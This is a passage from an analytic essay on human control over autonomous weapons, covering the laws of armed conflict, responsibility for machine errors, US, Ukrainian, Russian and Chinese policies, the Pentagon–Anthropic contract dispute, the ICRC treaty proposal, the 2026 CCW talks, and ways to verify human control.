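Designers can decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact. It might return to base, circle and try to reconnect, continue searching without attacking, or carry out the attack. The OFFSET vehicles often lost contact inside buildings and continued their assigned work, which was reasonable when the work was looking for tags. An armed drone that kept searching but held its fire would leave each decision to attack with a person. It could still bring back pictures, but a target might be gone by the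 time the link returned.

If a drone loses its link to the supervisor just after the supervisor approves an attack on a truck, nobody can call off the attack when a bus stops beside the truck. Designers could make the approval expire after ten seconds or require the drone to stop if the scene changes. An expiry time needs only a clock, but detecting a change in the scene depends on recognition software that nobody can correct while the link is down.

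## Laws and policies on human control

Courts and military lawyers have to judge orders given before launch by rules that governments wrote mostly with known targets in mind. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, apart from the treaties on mines. The most detailed rules are national policies, which governments can change on their own.

### What the law asks of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Russia, Ukraine and China have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts the treaty's core rules as customary law, which binds every state. These rules apply to the people who plan and order an attack, so a commander cannot pass the duty to obey them to a machine.

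The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must presume that they are, but the treaty gives no percentage at which doubt begins. A commander who has chosen a type of target, but not a particular one, relies on recognition software to apply this rule later. Where military vehicles are scarce, most of the vehicles the software picks out can be civilian, even with low error rates and an 80% match. The commander therefore has to know the traffic in the area as well as the software's test results. A soldier who surrenders also stops being a lawful target at once, and a commander giving an order an hour earlier cannot know who will surrender.

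The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose a commander expects a swarm to destroy eight military vehicles and kill two civilians. The attack might be lawful if the vehicles are rocket launchers firing on a town, but probably not if they are empty fuel trucks. The commander may not know at launch which kind of vehicle the swarm will attack.

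The total can also hide a strike that someone weighing it alone would probably call off. For example, seven of the vehicles may stand in open fields and the eighth, an empty truck, beside the house where both civilians die. Several states, including Britain and Germany, declared when they joined the protocol that they would weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole. They were not thinking of swarms, and it is unclear whether a four-hour search with eight strikes is one attack or eight.

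The rule of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. Nobody can cancel an attack by a drone that has no receiver. The duty to choose suitable weapons covers the decision to use such a drone, which weakens an army's defence that cancelling was not feasible. That defence is stronger if jamming would have cut any radio link, but even then the commander could have considered a fibre-optic drone, a shorter search or a different day.

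States that have joined the protocol must also review the legality of every new weapon. The protocol does not specify whether a weapon counts as new after a software update. If updates arrive every three weeks, a state that reviews only the original version may soon be using software that no lawyer has examined.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a learning machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He argued that programmers cannot foresee everything a learning weapon will do, that commanders do not control its choice of target, and that punishing the machine would be meaningless. He concluded that armies should not use such a weapon if nobody can justly be blamed for a wrongful death it causes.

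The usual reply is that a commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will do is to blame for launching it. States are also responsible for what their armed forces do, even when no individual is at fault, and may have to pay compensation.

The reply works better for states than for criminal courts. The doctrine of command responsibility covers superiors who fail to stop or punish crimes by their subordinates. A drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to charge the commander directly. The International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused meant to cause the harm or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events, but the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of unlawful attacks on civilians. A commander who knowingly took a 5% risk of hitting a bus might be convicted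 under the tribunal's standard but not the court's.

Tan gives a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a specific tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it starts searching for them one by one. If it then attacks an unlawful target, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation is responsible. An order to return if the formation had broken up would have avoided the problem, which suggests that commanders could close part of the gap in responsibility by writing better orders.

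In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the operators chose a particular petrol station in a city, and three people died beside it. A petrol station is normally a civilian object and becomes a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action, such as by fuelling army vehicles, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If this one did not qualify, whoever knowingly ordered the attack broke the law before the software selected a target, and deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime. If it did qualify, the operators still knew that civilians use petrol stations and had to weigh their likely deaths, and the drone's collision with a wall hardly excuses them.

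This case thus shows little sign of a responsibility gap, and the order also satisfies much of the tracing condition. To hold a trial, Ukraine would face the usual obstacles of identifying the operators and getting hold of them. An international register in The Hague has accepted claims for war damage in Ukraine since April 2024, but Russia has not agreed to pay them.

Suppose instead that the operators had ordered the drone to find a military truck on a road outside the city, and it had struck a bus. They would not have intended to kill civilians, so their guilt would depend on what they knew about the software's errors and the traffic. An engineer who knew of a fault might share the blame. If thorough tests had not revealed the fault, perhaps nobody would be guilty of a crime.

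Strikes can kill civilians without leading to criminal charges even when no autonomous weapon is involved. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because it found that the crew had not known the building was a hospital. Autonomy could make such outcomes more common by putting more distance between the order and the strike. That is a reason for stricter duties before launch, but it does not show that nobody can be responsible.

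### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, and the 2023 revision left the core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Engineers must test weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. If a weapon cannot finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Operators need training and controls they can understand.

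The directive exempts some weapons, such as supervised guns that defend a ship or base against sudden attacks, from the two reviews by senior officials.

The directive does not define an appropriate level of judgment. Tan cites a 2016 statement by American diplomats that the phrase is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the time available. This flexibility suits a document that covers both a ship's gun and a drone over a town, but it makes a breach hard to prove. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, watch the attack or be able to stop it in every case, so a commander's judgment before launch may be enough.

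Tan also thinks the directive is naturally read to mean that the American military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. That seems too strong, because the directive sets out how to get such a weapon approved, so the lack of a public approval is weak evidence of what the rules allow. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review.

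The directive is a policy, not a law. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems the Pentagon adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". In a letter to Hegseth that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

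The deadline was 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon has apparently not published a replacement. The 2023 text is therefore the best public guide to American rules, though officials may already be working from another draft.

### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine's reported ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people would rule out the test in which ten drones attacked soldiers near Bakhmut. In this respect it is stricter than the American directive, under which officials could in principle approve a similar weapon after review. But the directive is public and sets out who must approve what, while the Ukrainian rule is known mainly from press accounts that differ on its scope. If the rule was already in force in 2024, the Bakhmut test also suggests that a military unit could disregard it.

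Russia holds that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper for the CCW, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to the legal news service Jurist. Its claim about existing law has some force, since the order to attack the petrol station may well have been illegal under that law. But the general rules do not set a minimum level of human supervision, and Russia has been sending drones over a city with no way for anyone to recall them.

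China said in April 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its papers for the CCW describe such weapons by five features:

- they carry a lethal payload;
- no person takes part at any stage of the mission;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill indiscriminately;
- they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations.

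A weapon apparently must meet all five criteria to qualify. The later V2Us, which have no modem, meet the first and probably the third, but nothing suggests they keep learning in flight. China could therefore support its own ban and still build a drone like the V2U. A 2022 paper also describes a class of acceptable autonomous weapons that stay under human control.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

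A company can also set limits through its software contracts. Anthropic's Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on classified American networks. Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, and on 27 February Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would treat the company as a supply-chain risk. That label, normally used for foreign adversaries, bars it from defence work.

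The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary because law or military policy already covered both subjects they addressed, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. This argument is unconvincing for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive permits them after review, and the White House ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive three months later.

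The Pentagon argued more convincingly that a commander who relies on software in an operation needs to know it will keep working. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, a senior official wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might cut off its software. Anthropic suggested that the exchange was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it.

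Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The majority held that the law covers any supplier who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. They thought Anthropic met this test because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term, not because of the company's views.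 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor who openly enforces its terms.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support. According to Vincent (2026) in DefenseScoop, they argued that the Pentagon never properly examined the risks of the two uses Anthropic had refused. The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

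Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are safe or lawful, and a victory for Anthropic would not restrict these weapons. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Under June's presidential memorandum, suppliers also need government approval to disable or change a model that soldiers depend on. A contractual limit can therefore delay a use or draw attention to it, but only until the customer finds another supplier.

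### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed a treaty with two bans and a set of limits. The first ban would cover autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second would cover those designed or used to attack people. All other autonomous weapons would be subject to limits:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars.
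- Users would have to restrict the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- Users could employ them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- A person would have to supervise them and be able to step in or switch them off in time.

The case for the second ban is that a person's legal status often depends on behaviour. A soldier may be surrendering, or a farmer may be carrying a rifle to protect livestock. A missile in flight doesn't raise this problem. Zachary Kallenborn, who wants some swarms classed as weapons of mass destruction, draws a similar distinction in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*. He thinks some military powers might accept a treaty limited to anti-personnel weapons that use machine learning, much as the 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. He also suggests sorting autonomous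 weapons into tiers of risk, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with chemicals. Guns that defend ships would be in the lowest tier, and weapons that use learned software to hunt people would be in a much higher one.

The table applies the ICRC's proposal and the two national policies to three uses. Each attack would still have to obey the law of armed conflict under the proposal or either policy.

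| Use | ICRC proposal | American directive | Ukraine's reported rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at missiles while its crew watches | Allowed within limits | Allowed without the senior review | Allowed |
| Drones without a link attack any soldier in an area | Banned | Possible after senior review | Banned |
| A drone without a link searches a city for propane tanks | Ruled out by the limits | Possible after senior review | Apparently not covered |

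In the last case, the drone would be targeting an object rather than a person, so a ban on anti-personnel weapons alone would not have prevented the Zaporizhzhia strike, but the limits on targets and places would have.

The ban on unpredictable weapons is the hardest part to apply. A learned swarm policy is difficult to predict in detail, but so is the exact path of a homing missile. Negotiators would have to decide what users must be able to predict. A well-tested swarm might pass if users only have to predict that it will stay in its area and strike military vehicles, but almost any weapon that searches for targets would fail if they have to predict which vehicles it will strike and when. The requirement for supervision would also exclude most drones built to work through jamming, the kind Russia and Ukraine most want.

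### The CCW talks in 2026

The text that the CCW's expert group adopted on 4 September defines lethal autonomous weapons. This removed an obstacle, since states had often used disagreement over definitions as a reason to delay, but a definition does not ban anything by itself. Its reference to loss of life may also leave room to argue that it excludes weapons built only to destroy unoccupied equipment. The group's 2025 working drafts also included possible duties, such as keeping "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and limiting targets, duration and area.

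The convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was enough. The CCW decides by consensus, so one opponent can block a proposal however many states support it. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the negotiations ran into the early hours of Saturday. The delegates did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

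States at the conference told the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group is to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and states will decide only after the drafting. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

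Both reactions are fair. The group now has to write provisions, which commits states to more than another discussion. But the opponents have given up nothing. They can use the consensus rule again in 2028 and can weaken the draft before then, since those writing it will want a text that every state can accept.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as frustrated states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, but such a treaty can still make a weapon less acceptable and discourage companies from producing it. However, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the mine treaty since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which suggests that states near a powerful rival might also abandon a ban on autonomous weapons.

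### Can anyone verify human control?

Satellites can count missile silos because silos are large and stay in place, but they cannot show whether a military is following a rule that a person must approve each attack. One Molniya drone may need a pilot to choose its target while another that looks identical does not, and a technician could convert a drone from one type to the other after inspectors had left.

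Inspectors could check whether drones carry a declared version of software without reading it. A standard program can calculate a short code, or fingerprint, from any software, and even a tiny change to the software almost certainly produces a different fingerprint. An army could declare the fingerprint of its approved version and let inspectors check drones picked at random. If one drone in twenty at a large depot carried other software, checking 60 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a match would show only that the software was the declared version. Inspectors would have to examine the software itself to learn whether it waits for a person's approval, and they would never see drones that the army kept elsewhere.

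#### Logs

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including the images the operator saw and the order to strike. Each army would send only the record's digital fingerprint to a treaty organisation. If another state later challenged the attack, the army could open the record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it.

This would protect secrets and could settle some disputes. The times in a log would show, for example, how long analysts in Gaza spent on each name. However, a log can prove that someone pressed a button but not that they thought about it. If a drone has no link when it explodes, its images are destroyed, so only the orders given before launch would survive. An army could also refuse to open a damaging record or never register the attack. Logs are therefore more useful to a government that wants to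 supervise its own forces than to a rival that suspects cheating.

#### Test disclosure

If states published how they test autonomous weapons, others could see whether they had tested them in snow, near civilians or with the communications link cut. A state that disclosed nothing would invite suspicion. Shared methods might also help less experienced armies avoid dangerous mistakes, which would benefit their neighbours.

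The objection to publishing detailed test results is that an enemy could use them to find a weapon's weaknesses. For example, an enemy that knows a recogniser fails in fog will move in fog. States could publish their test procedures and the range of conditions tested but keep the failures secret. Readers would then know that the weapon had been tested, but not whether it had passed. A later update to the weapon could also make even an honest report out of date.

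#### Limits on numbers and targets

A cap on the size of a swarm would reduce the harm from a fault that all its drones share. Inspectors might be able to enforce a cap for large drones that need runways or special launch vehicles, but enforcing one for small drones would be nearly impossible. Ukraine buys small drones by the million, many small workshops can build them, and counting them would not show how many choose their own targets.

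Limits on target types are easier to check after an attack. A series of strikes on petrol stations suggests what the drones' users are looking for, and the wrecks in Zaporizhzhia reportedly contained a readable list of target types. States could look for such evidence without visiting a rival's factories. But a treaty that relied on wreckage would give every army a reason to encrypt its software, and a user could change the list of target types shortly before launch.

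If a violation were proven, states would still have to decide how to respond. Kallenborn asks whether a state that used a banned weapon should face sanctions, and when the UN Security Council should approve military action. The United States, Russia and China can each veto such a decision. He also points out that dealing with terrorist groups would require separate measures, because simple autonomous weapons are within an amateur's reach.

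#### Crisis hotlines

Governments can't verify anything through a hotline, but hotlines are cheap and require no inspections. If a patrolling swarm fires because of a fault, its owner could call the other government, say that nobody ordered the attack and announce that the swarm is withdrawing. The other government could believe the withdrawal more easily than the explanation, because it could watch the swarm leave. Rules agreed beforehand would help. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in 1972 on how their warships should behave near each other, and their navies met regularly to discuss incidents.

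A call between governments could affect what they do after an exchange of fire, but it could not stop one that lasts a few seconds. It could help only if the other government accepts it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China declined.
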